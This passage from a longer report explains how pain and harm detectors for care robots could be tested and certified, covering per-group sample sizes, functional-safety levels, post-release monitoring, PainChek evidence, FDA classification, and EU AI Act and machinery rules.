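Each group needs its own sample, because a detector with a low average miss rate can still have a high one for Black men or people with Parkinson's disease. Eight groups that don't overlap would need almost 9,000 events from about 890 people. The total is smaller if groups overlap, since a woman with dementia counts towards both the sample of women and the sample of people with dementia.

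The lowest score among the groups matters most for safety, but with small samples it is partly bad luck. If a detector's true catch rate is 90% in each of eight groups and testers record 20 independent events per group, there is about a two in three chance that at least one group will score 80% or lower. Testers should publish the number of people, the number of events and the upper bound on the miss rate for every group, so readers can judge whether a low score may be due to a small sample. If a group has too few people for a useful bound, the maker hasn't shown the robot is safe for that group.

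### Where the painful events can come from

Testers may not hurt frail people to find out whether a robot detects their pain. They have six main sources of data instead, and each provides evidence about a different part of the detector's performance.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Mild stimuli with consent | Whether and how fast the detector responds to pain that begins at a known moment | Responses to severe pain, or from people who can't consent |
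| Recordings of necessary care | Real pain in the people whom the robot will handle | How they would react to a robot |
| Actors | Responses to rare situations, blocked views and confusing behaviour | How often the detector misses real pain |
| Robot patients | The robot's timing and reaction at known forces, over thousands of repetitions | Whether the detector recognises human pain |
| Synthetic faces | Which groups need a closer check | The true miss rate for any group |
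| Silent running beside carers | Misses and false alarms at the rate at which pain really occurs | What happens when the robot acts on the detector's output |

For mild stimuli, volunteers can press a button when the pain starts and stop the test whenever they like. The results will mostly describe healthy adults.

Recordings of necessary care come closer to the robot's real work. Injections, dressing changes and physiotherapy hurt whether or not they are filmed, so the study adds no pain, though it does reduce the patient's privacy. If a patient can't consent, a representative needs to decide for them, and the researchers should stop filming if the patient seems to object.

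Actors have played patients in medical training for decades. They can talk, groan and stiffen their muscles on request, and can repeat a movement, such as turning the face into a pillow, twenty times in an afternoon. But a detector's score on actors is a poor guide to its miss rate on people in real pain or distress. FaceReader, for example, did much better on posed expressions than on spontaneous ones.

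Robot patients can replace actors in tests where a real arm has to press hard. *Auditory—Tactile Congruence for Synthesis of Adaptive Pain Expressions in RoboPatients* (Nadipineni, Sirithunge and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for training clinicians, with a silicone abdomen on four force sensors and a face that shows pain as the pressure rises. Twenty people pressed it with forces of 5 to 20 N in 7,680 trials and judged whether its cries fitted the force. Pitch influenced their answers more than loudness did.

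A robot patient of this kind could measure the delay between a press and the release of pressure very precisely. But it would be a circular test of pain recognition, because its face expresses pain with four action units that all count towards PSPI. A detector trained on PSPI would therefore probably do well.

In silent running, the detector runs while human carers work and records its output, but nobody acts on it. This can supply enough painful events to meet the required sample size. If 20 of 1,000 transfers hurt, one person would have about ten painful events in 500 transfers. At four transfers a day, 111 people would provide the 1,110 events in about four months.

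Labelling is the expensive part, because staff also have to ask people about transfers that passed without an alarm. Testers need a rule for what to do when the detector seems to have detected a serious injury that the carer missed, because it would be wrong to wait until the end of the study to mention it. If the detector is a medical device, regulators may ask for further tests, such as those in the special controls of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

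### The whole robot

A test on recordings measures how reliably a detector catches painful events, but not whether the robot then reacts correctly. A robot with an excellent detector can still hurt people if the command arrives late or the arm backs away in the wrong direction. If the detector catches 99% of painful events in time and the robot reacts correctly to 95% of those, it protects people in about 94% of painful events.

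Simulators can test far more situations than a laboratory can, including dangerous ones. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards report, physical tests are still necessary to check the simulator and to reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop. For the bedside robot, testers could start with a dummy with force sensors in its shoulder. They would measure the time until the pressure is gone, because the robot's arm can stop moving while still pressing.

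The testers should also cause faults on purpose, for example by covering the camera in the middle of a transfer, unplugging the microphone, slowing down the network or crashing the computer that runs the detector. Each time, the robot has to end up in the safe state that the specification describes. The testers can then try the robot with healthy volunteers who have a stop button, and after that with a few residents while a carer stays beside the bed.

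Engineers can't yet certify that a humanoid robot will stop safely when commanded to. Ding and colleagues surrounded their humanoid's work area with certified equipment, including a light curtain that detects when somebody reaches in. They could account for every step up to the stop command. A factory arm would then lose power and come to rest, but a humanoid has to keep balancing to stop safely, and nobody has established how often its balance software fails. A harm detector on a humanoid would depend on the same software to stop the robot safely.

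### Dangerous failures per hour

Engineers who certify machinery assess how often a safety function fails dangerously. Under ISO 13849, this helps determine the function's performance level, from PL a (the weakest) to PL e. According to Pilz, the level a function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. If a robot could break a woman's hip each time it lifts her, and she can't move away, the risk rates highest on all three factors, so protection against that injury would need PL e.

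IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, gives the range for performance level (PL) a as one dangerous failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Designers of robots that work beside people commonly aim for PL d, where the range is one in 1 million to 10 million hours.

Suppose a care robot would cause harm once in every 100 hours of hands-on work if nothing stopped it, and its detector misses 10% of these events. That leaves one undetected event in every 1,000 hours.

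| | Per million hours |
|---|---|
| Unprotected events with the detector | 1,000 |
| Dangerous failures at PL a | 10 to 100 |
| Dangerous failures at PL d | 0.1 to 1 |
| Dangerous failures of a reference emergency stop, before its power switches | About 0.006 |

The last row adds two figures that Ding and colleagues cite from a Siemens example, one for the button and one for the controller. A robot giving six hours of hands-on care a day would have an unprotected event about twice a year, and a fleet of 1,000 would have six a day.

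The developers would have to reduce the detector's miss rate from 10% to 0.01% to bring its figure down to the upper limit for PL d. Proving the lower rate would take about 30,000 independent events without a miss, or about 111,000 events from 11,100 people if the events were clustered as in the earlier example.

The table makes the detector look safer than it is in one respect, because a dangerous failure of an emergency stop hurts someone only if they need the stop before the fault is repaired, whereas every event in the first row is a person who has been hurt. But the performance levels were designed with injuries in mind, and many of the missed events might be a few seconds of moderate pain, so in that respect the comparison is too strict. A failure rate is also only one of the requirements for a performance level. Engineers must show, for example, that the system detects most of its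 own faults and that one cause can't easily disable both of its channels.

The figure of one harm per 100 hours is invented, and it affects the result as much as the miss rate does. If softer padding and gentler movements reduced harm to once in 10,000 hours, the same detector would leave 10 unprotected events per million hours, which is within the range for PL a. Most makers will find it easier to make these changes than to improve the detector.

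### Faultless and still inadequate

Failure rates for safety functions traditionally describe equipment that breaks or software that doesn't do what its designers specified. A harm detector can also miss pain when its equipment works and its software runs as written. For example, the camera may deliver a sharp picture and the network may compute its score correctly, but a woman in pain gets a low score because her face is stiff. Replacing the camera or adding a second identical computer would not raise her score.

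ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It is used to assess whether a function that works as intended is good enough for the situations it will meet. The Cruise accident is a clear example, because the investigators found no fault that could have contributed to it. The makers of a care robot would list the situations in which its detector performs badly, such as a hidden face, a quiet patient or a numb foot, and then redesign the robot for those situations or restrict its use. They would also have to keep looking for situations that nobody has listed, which is a reason to test in real care homes even after good results in the laboratory.

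The Bureau of Indian Standards report applies similar thinking to AI in general. It explains that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under the existing standards and the second with additional methods. The report lists no known way to reduce the risk of the third class enough. Most pain detectors are deep learning models, which the report places in the second or third class.

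This report offers guidance but no binding requirements. ISO/IEC's planned specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to include requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that constrain an AI system. Voting on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

### The only barrier or an extra one

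Camera software can come close to the failure rates allowed for machinery if the task is easy to measure. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, predict where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, with a margin of error around each joint. The robot moves only if it could stop before reaching any of them. They put the chance of a failed prediction at 1.3%. They replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and only four led to a dangerous contact. From this they calculate at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, which is just inside the range for PL d.

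They call this result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, partly because their system has a single channel with no backup. All the test movements came from one person, so the bound may not hold for people who move differently. The method also can't be used to test a harm detector, because a simulator can calculate whether an arm touches a body but not whether the touch hurts.

For now, then, a harm detector shouldn't be a person's only protection from serious injury. The force limits, padding and joint-angle limits should make the robot acceptably safe with the detector switched off. In the Bureau's report, such a detector would fall under usage level C, which includes AI that reduces risk further and whose failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable. Ding and colleagues treated their humanoid's laser scanner in a similar way. The scanner stops the robot in front of obstacles, but they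 left it out of the safety case because they couldn't establish its failure rate.

An extra barrier can still greatly reduce harm. In the earlier example, if physical limits prevent nine out of ten harms, one per 1,000 hours is left, and a detector that misses 10% of those lets through one per 10,000 hours. The reduction will be smaller if the harms that get past the limits are also the hardest to detect, which is the same problem as correlated misses between a camera and a microphone.

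Designers will be tempted to use up this gain by raising the robot's force limits, because a stronger, faster robot can lift heavier people and finish sooner. But if they raise a limit because the detector seems to make the extra force acceptable, the detector becomes part of the safety function, and they need the evidence required for one, including the 30,000 events.

Pain from a joint that flared up overnight is a harder case because no fixed limit prevents it, so the detector may be the only automatic protection. A squeeze bulb connected directly to the robot's stop circuit adds a second protection for people who can use it, and engineers can rate its switch and wiring in the ordinary way. For someone who can't use the bulb, a carer has to provide the second protection.

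The makers also have to check what harm an added detector can do. If it can stop the robot while a patient is half standing, a false alarm is a hazard, so they have to show that the robot supports the patient's weight through every stop.

### After release

A robot's log records false stops but not missed harms, so a maker who checks only the log may think a detector is improving when it is missing more harms. In the example of 1,000 transfers, the robot stopped 67 times. If it stopped only 40 times in the next 1,000 transfers with similar patients, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The detector might be making fewer false stops, or it might be missing more harms because hand cream has smeared its lens.

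To find misses, staff have to check transfers in which the detector gave no alert. Most of these are painless, so staff have to check many. At a rate of 2 painful transfers per 933 without an alert, a random sample of 100 would include a painful one only about 19% of the time. Staff would need to check about 1,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They can improve the odds by also checking the transfers most likely to hurt, such as those of people with a new injury, as long as they keep these results separate from the random sample.

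A detector's working conditions can change even when its software stays the same, for example when a ward admits more people with advanced dementia or replaces its lamps. Engineers call this drift. The Bureau's report recommends collecting field data to check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and adding reported incidents to the scenarios for later tests.

Testers should retest the detector after every update, and whenever the robot gets a new camera, a different alarm threshold or a faster motor. Two versions with the same average miss rate can fail different people. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 100 of the same 1,000 painful events, but only 60 of the misses are the same. The new version then misses 40 events that the old one caught, and if most of them involve a few residents, the update has made the robot more dangerous for those residents. Testers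 should therefore compare the versions event by event. They also need to add new people to the test regularly, because developers who test every version on the same recordings will gradually fit the detector to those recordings.

A detector that keeps learning on the ward is hard to test because it continues to change after passing its tests. A program that only updates its record of each person's neutral face has a milder form of this problem. The makers can freeze the model, release changes in batches, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse. If the robot relies on another company's general model, the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing it.

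Some signs of failure are visible to staff without any statistics:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The robot says "cannot tell" more often | A dirty or displaced camera, new lighting |
| A resident complains of pain, but the robot never stops for them | The detector can't read this person |
| Bruises or torn skin appear after transfers without an alarm | Injury without pain, or missed pain |
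| Staff often override the stops | Too many false alarms, or a threshold that doesn't suit the ward |
| The robot takes longer to release pressure | Worn brakes, a slow network, a larger model after an update |

Before release, the makers should decide who receives reports of injuries or missed pain and who can take the robot out of service. A single torn heel, or one resident whose pain the robot repeatedly misses, is reason enough for a carer to watch every transfer until someone finds the cause.

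## Use in care and the approvals it requires

Care homes have used software that scores pain for years, but a person reads the score and decides what to do. Robots have also begun to work in care, mostly at tasks that don't involve holding anyone. A robot that changed how it moved a resident because software judged them to be in pain would combine the two technologies. Its makers would have to deal with separate rules for medical software, for software that reads emotions, and for machines.

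### PainChek in daily use

The PainChek app comes from an Australian company of the same name. A carer points a phone or tablet at a person's face for three seconds while an AI model analyses it, and then fills in a checklist. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, list six domains:

| Domain | Signs | Who detects them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
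| Face | 9 | AI | Lowered brow |
| Voice | 9 | Carer | Crying |
| Movement | 7 | Carer | Restlessness |
| Behaviour | 7 | Carer | Aggression |
| Activity | 4 | Carer | Altered sleep |
| Body | 6 | Carer | Rapid breathing |

Each sign adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain. The AI checks for nine facial movements, so it can contribute at most nine points. Even if it detects all nine, the app reports only mild pain unless the carer ticks at least three other signs. A person with a stiff face can still reach the severe category if the carer ticks 16.

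A robot working without a carer could detect only the nine facial signs and would need other ways to detect the rest. A microphone could pick up crying, but altered sleep takes a night to observe. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* (Félix, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assessment takes around three minutes, which is fast enough for a decision about painkillers but too slow for a robot whose arm is pressing on a sore shoulder.

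Félix's group tested the app with 19 carers in two Portuguese care homes, using a fictional resident. A full assessment took about five and a half minutes on average. More than 95% succeeded at eight of the nine tasks, but only 8 of the 19 could start an assessment, stop partway and save it for later. This weakness matters because carers are often interrupted.

Hoti and colleagues analysed 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents who could not reliably report their own pain. Nearly 15,000 staff made the assessments between February 2018 and June 2023, 93% of them in Australia and most of the rest in the UK. Residents had about 24 assessments each on average, and 52.8% scored above 6 at least once. These figures show that care homes use the app routinely, but they can't be used to judge its accuracy because the data include no separate measure of pain.

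In *Digital decoding of the multidimensional pain experience in people living with dementia*, which PainChek funded, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) report on the same assessments. The odds of higher pain were 2.5 times as high after movement as at rest, which supports testing a transfer robot's detector while people are moving. The odds were about 28 times as high when carers ticked "distress" as when they didn't, but that tick adds a point to the pain score, so the calculation partly compares the score with itself.

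### Agreement with another checklist

The main US evidence comes from 103 residents with moderate to severe dementia, in four nursing homes in Iowa and one in New York. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, an observer checklist. Neither saw the other's result. They assessed each resident at rest and after movement, in up to ten sessions. The table combines results from *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) with the confidence intervals and repeat results that PainChek publishes for US users.

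| Pain level | Agreement with Abbey | 95% confidence interval | Predictive value | Same level on a repeat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 88.7–96.8% | 75.5% | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | 89% | 56% |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4–86.8% | 82.8% | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | 38.3% | 25% |

Agreement is the share of Abbey ratings at a given level that PainChek matched. Predictive value is the share of PainChek results at that level that Abbey confirmed. Severe pain was rare, and Mak and colleagues think this explains the low predictive value of PainChek's severe-pain results. Similarly, the rarity of pain lowered the share of justified stops in the example of 1,000 transfers.

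The 75.5% matters more for a robot, because it means that when PainChek reported no pain, the Abbey rater found at least mild pain about a quarter of the time. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the Abbey scores, since repeated Abbey scores were less consistent (0.59, where 1 is perfect) than repeated PainChek scores (0.73).

The study met its targets for every level except mild pain. But the targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet, because only the estimate had to exceed 73%. For mild pain, the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 73%, and neither moderate nor severe pain would have met that target. PainChek warns users that the app's ability to assess severe pain is uncertain because so few residents had it.

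The study also excluded anyone who could not make some or all facial expressions, for example because of facial palsy. Its results therefore don't apply to some of the people whose pain a face reader is most likely to miss. PainChek acknowledges that the participants were less diverse than the US population, but it reports that race and ethnicity did not affect the results. It also cites published research that the core facial expressions of pain are the same across racial groups.

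Two researchers on the US study, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeff Hughes, listed PainChek as their affiliation. Both also worked on the Portuguese test and the analyses of 2.1 million assessments. Pu, Coppieters and colleagues, a team from outside the company, used the app with PARO, a robotic seal. *Associations between facial expressions and observational pain in residents with dementia* reports their 1,820 assessments of 46 residents before and after sessions with the seal. Six of the nine facial movements were associated with higher pain scores. The other three, raised cheeks, tightened eyelids and pulled lip corners, were not, although PSPI counts the first two. The team concluded that human observers need to validate the facial analysis further before anyone relies on it for clinical decisions.

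### What the FDA authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration classified the PainChek Adult app as a Class II medical device in October 2025. Class II devices must meet requirements beyond the general rules for all devices, but they don't need the full approval process used for the riskiest ones. The order, FDA (2025), covers use of the app by trained health professionals to help assess pain in nursing home residents who have moderate to severe dementia and can't speak. The app is available only on prescription.

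The FDA attached special controls, which also apply to later products of the same type:

- Clinical tests on the intended patients must show how accurate and repeatable the results are, compared with a relevant reference standard.
- The maker has to verify the software, analyse its hazards, and describe its algorithm, inputs and outputs in detail.
- Tests with users must show that they can operate the app and understand its results from the instructions alone.
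- The label has to describe the test results, the patients in the tests and in the training data, and any groups for whom the device may work badly.
- The label must also explain the risks of misreading the output, and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool.

The FDA describes the device as "intended for adjunctive use", so professionals have to weigh its output alongside everything else they know about the patient. A robot that stopped or carried on because of the score alone would be using the device in a way that the order doesn't cover. The order's list of risks also includes only wrong treatment after a false positive and no treatment after a false negative, not harm from a machine that is moving the patient. The woman with the arthritic shoulder is outside the authorised group because she can talk.

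The labelling rule would still be useful for care robots. If a label named the groups for whom a detector may fail, a care home would know not to rely on the face camera for a resident with facial palsy.

### Care robots in 2025 and 2026

Most of the care robots in recent news reports talk to people, watch them or support their movements. The systems in the table come from Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) and ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026).

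| System | What it senses | Who or what acts on the result | Does a robot's movement depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home sensors in Hefei, China | Door use and smoke | Relatives, community workers and officials | No |
| Screening robot in Hefei | Face, eyes, small body movements and physiological signals | Whoever reads its report | None reported |
| Stretch 4 in New Hampshire | Spoken answers | The robot, which starts an exercise video after a "yes" | Not on signs of distress |
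| Leg exoskeleton from Anhui Sanlian | The wearer's leg movements | The exoskeleton, which adds or reduces support | Yes, on movement but not distress |

The Hefei screening robot comes closest to a distress detector. A community centre there uses it to assess older people's mental health. Large AI models analyse their faces and movements, and the robot combines the results with physiological signals to produce a report on each person's mental state. Xinhua gives no accuracy figures. Because facial expressions of emotion vary so much between people, the centre would be wise to treat a worrying report as a reason to talk to the person, and an unremarkable one as weak evidence that they are well.

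The home sensors are much simpler. They cover more than 600 people who live alone, mostly aged 80 or over. If a door sensor registers no activity for 24 hours, a community worker gets an alert. The system produces about a dozen alerts a day, roughly one per home every 50 days, which is few enough for people to follow up each one. Xinhua doesn't report what share of them turn out to be emergencies. The screening robot's centre also has radar fall detectors. These can shorten the time someone lies on the floor after a fall but, like the door sensors, they don't prevent falls.

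In Durham, New Hampshire, a university laboratory is testing Stretch 4, a wheeled robot, with Brian Marquis, who has dementia after a brain injury, and his wife Brenda. The robot reminds him to eat lunch and drink water, and asks him to answer yes or no before it starts an exercise video. Asking works here because he can answer and nothing is pressing on him. According to an article describing the trial, a humanoid could trip and fall on someone with limited mobility, an accident that better face reading would not prevent.

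Robots that apply something to the body carry more risk. Guangming Daily's *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* (2026) describes a robot in Beijing that performs moxibustion, a traditional treatment that warms the skin with burning mugwort. As the robot moved along one woman's back, other residents asked whether it burned, and she told them it was warm and comfortable. Someone with nerve damage might give the same answer while their skin was burning, so a robot like this needs a temperature limit that applies whatever the person says.

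Care workers most want help with lifting, which is also where a robot could easily hurt someone. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports on two surveys by Kyung Hee University in South Korea. The 115 nursing home workers surveyed rated moving residents as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 out of 100, and it was the task for which they most wanted AI-driven machines. Of 104 people aged 65 and over, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies. The government plans to move in stages from smart-home trials to supplying care robots, with public support such as vouchers.

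At the same event, Tamon Miyake of Waseda University in Japan presented research on humanoids that dress people and change their position. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University described a feeding robot that spent a month in a home. These projects involve the kind of contact where a harm detector would be most useful, but they are research, not routine care.

None of these reports mentions an injury, but that is weak evidence of safety because news articles and conference talks are not incident records, and the reports don't give the number of hours the robots have worked.

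None of the deployed systems slows down, stops or lets go because software has judged that someone is in pain or afraid, and there seems to be no public example of a care robot that does. The closest parallel is in cars, where detecting a bodily state can directly change how the machine moves. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe systems that monitor a driver's face, eyes and posture for drowsiness or sudden illness, and can then alert the driver or take over and bring the car to a safe stop. This task is simpler than a bedside robot's because the system doesn't have to determine whether the car is causing the problem.

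### Pain and fear under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats pain detection and fear detection differently. It defines emotion recognition as the use of AI to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, interprets this definition, listing happiness, sadness, anger and several other emotions and excluding "physical states, such as pain or fatigue".

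The Commission's draft guidelines apply the definition to examples. The table adds the bedside robot.

| What the software does | Is it emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Scores pain from a face | No |
| Detects that a driver is falling asleep | No |
| Counts smiles without interpreting them | No |
| Infers a caller's anger from pitch and volume | Yes |
| Tracks a wearer's mood through a smartwatch | Yes |
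| Judges from a patient's face that she is afraid of falling | Probably, since the list of emotions is open |

Emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Makers of these systems will have to meet requirements including risk management, data quality and human oversight. A robot that stopped only for pain would avoid this classification, but one that also stopped for fear probably would not. Makers therefore have a legal reason to leave out fear detection, even though a person held in a hoist may suffer more from fear than from pain. They could instead have the robot stop whenever someone raises their voice or hand, which isn't emotion recognition as long as the software doesn't infer an emotion from the signal.

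Pain researchers might object to the Act's distinction between pain and emotion, because IASP defines pain as both a sensory and an emotional experience. The Act's reasons for caution about emotion recognition also apply partly to pain. *Recital 44* states that expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Expressions of pain also vary between people, so a pain detector can be unreliable even if the emotion rules don't cover it.

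The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt. According to ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines*, a system used in healthcare needs a clearly defined medical purpose to qualify for the exemption, such as diagnosing a patient from their voice or movements.

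A care home is also a workplace, so a bedside camera will film carers as well as residents. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says that organisations using such systems need safeguards against detecting workers' emotions. If a robot looks for fear in a resident's face, its software should discard staff faces before it analyses anything.

A robot like the one in Hefei would probably count as a high-risk emotion recognition system in the EU. A talking companion might too, if its maker intended it to infer a user's feelings from voice or video calls. The Commission's draft doesn't class language-only companions as high-risk in themselves.

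### When a detector is a safety component

A pain detector can still be high-risk under the AI Act as a safety component of a product such as a medical device. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that AI is a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. Such a component is high-risk if the product also needs an assessment by an independent body.

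A harm detector that stops a robot's arm closely fits the description. The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm and triggering a safe stop. Its examples of failures include false negatives, false positives, late outputs and drift.

It is less clear whether a detector that only spares people pain is a safety component. The draft lists injury, impaired body functions and serious psychological trauma as harm to health. The list is not complete, but it doesn't mention brief pain that leaves no damage, such as pain from pressure on an arthritic shoulder. A maker could argue that padding and force limits prevent injury and that the detector only adds comfort, which the draft doesn't count as a safety function. But the detector would still be a safety component if its failure could injure someone, for example if a false stop left a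 patient half standing.

The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that adding a human supervisor doesn't by itself change a system's risk classification. It also warns that a general AI model can become high-risk if its documents don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. This gives makers of vision-language models a legal reason to rule out safety-critical work, as Google DeepMind does for Gemini Robotics ER 2. A robot maker that used such a model as a harm detector anyway would have to justify that choice itself.

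The Commission published these guidelines as drafts on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Machinery rules and the new dates

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, will be the main law for most robots sold as machines. A European Parliament summary lists six kinds of product that an outside body must assess before sale, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". This category clearly covers a harm detector that keeps learning on the ward. Most developers of safety software would prefer to train a network once and then freeze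 it, and makers may dispute whether the category also covers such a network.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the EU's official text, applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full to the same machine could create overlaps. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

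EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates for a care robot are now:

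| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools |
| August 2026 | The duty to tell people when emotion recognition is used on them |
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices, and the new AI requirements for machinery |

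A maker could therefore sell a robot with a harm detector in 2027, before the detailed AI requirements apply. The robot would still have to meet the general safety rules for machinery, and the detector might need an outside assessment. If the maker says the robot is for treatment, such as bending stiff knees, medical device law also applies, and the robot may have to pass different tests.

### ISO 13482 and its critics

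ISO has been slow to replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, its standard for non-medical care robots. Voting on a draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), ran from August to November 2024. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows that the final draft entered formal approval in July 2025 and was still at that stage in June 2026.

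The new edition of ISO 13482 will cover service robots for personal and professional use and add more on functional safety. ISO says that it is not intended for medical applications. The same robot arm could therefore come under ISO 13482 when it helps a woman out of bed at home and under medical standards when it gives her physiotherapy, although it could hurt her shoulder in the same way in either case.

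In July 2025 the Institution of Mechanical Engineers published a report on socially assistive robots, which Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* summarises. The report warns that the strict standards for industrial and hospital robots don't adequately cover homes, where there are children, pets and untrained users. It also found no clear UK framework for care robots in the home. ISO 13482 is voluntary, and the report recommends that the government enforce standards based on it through legislation and certification, with a dedicated regulator and continuous monitoring.

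Massimiliano Zecca, who co-led the report, says that a home care robot has to monitor a person's wellbeing as well as follow their commands. Standards based on contact forces don't test this. To monitor wellbeing properly, a robot would need to observe people much more closely, which would make privacy harder to protect.

### Consent to constant filming

PainChek scans a resident's face for three seconds per assessment. Over the five years that Hoti and colleagues studied, residents had about 24 assessments each, or just over a minute of scanning per resident. A robot that filmed four five-minute transfers a day would record 20 minutes daily and exceed that five-year total during its first transfer. It would also film residents while they were undressed, in pain or confused.

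Older people often most want help in places where they least want a camera. In the Korean survey, safety checks during bathing and toilet use were the most popular function, chosen by 32.7%. A force sensor in the robot's arm can detect resistance without taking a picture, and a radar fall detector doesn't record a recognisable face. Both give less information than a camera, but they are a good choice for a bathroom because they are more private.

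A resident with advanced dementia often can't give informed consent. In the US PainChek study, a legal representative signed for each resident. Staff had made the 2.1 million assessments as part of ordinary care, and PainChek supplied them to researchers with identities removed, under its agreements with care providers. The providers had separate agreements with residents or their representatives about such use. This arrangement may be reasonable for checklists and scores, but video of someone's face is much harder to make anonymous. A robot's maker should ask separately for permission to use the detector, to store recordings and to train new models on them, so that a resident can accept the first and refuse the others.

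Privacy also conflicts with safety checks on the detector. If a maker deletes every recording immediately, staff can't look for missed harms in transfers that set off no alarm, or investigate a bruise that appears the next day. One compromise is to process video on the robot, keep force readings and scores, store pictures only from stops and a small random sample of other transfers, and delete those pictures after a fixed period. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' report also calls for encryption, secure storage and informed consent, through updated data laws or new laws for robots. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but White & Case reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus took effect.

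Room-mates, visitors and staff will also appear in the recordings. A room-mate who objects can't easily leave, so the camera should cover only the bed where the robot is working, and a light should show when the camera is on.

Consent means little if refusing the camera leaves the person with a less safe robot or no help. If the woman with the arthritic shoulder doesn't want to be filmed, the robot can still use its force sensors, gentle limits and a squeeze bulb, with a carer present if those aren't enough. If she doesn't want a robot to touch her at all, a carer should move her.
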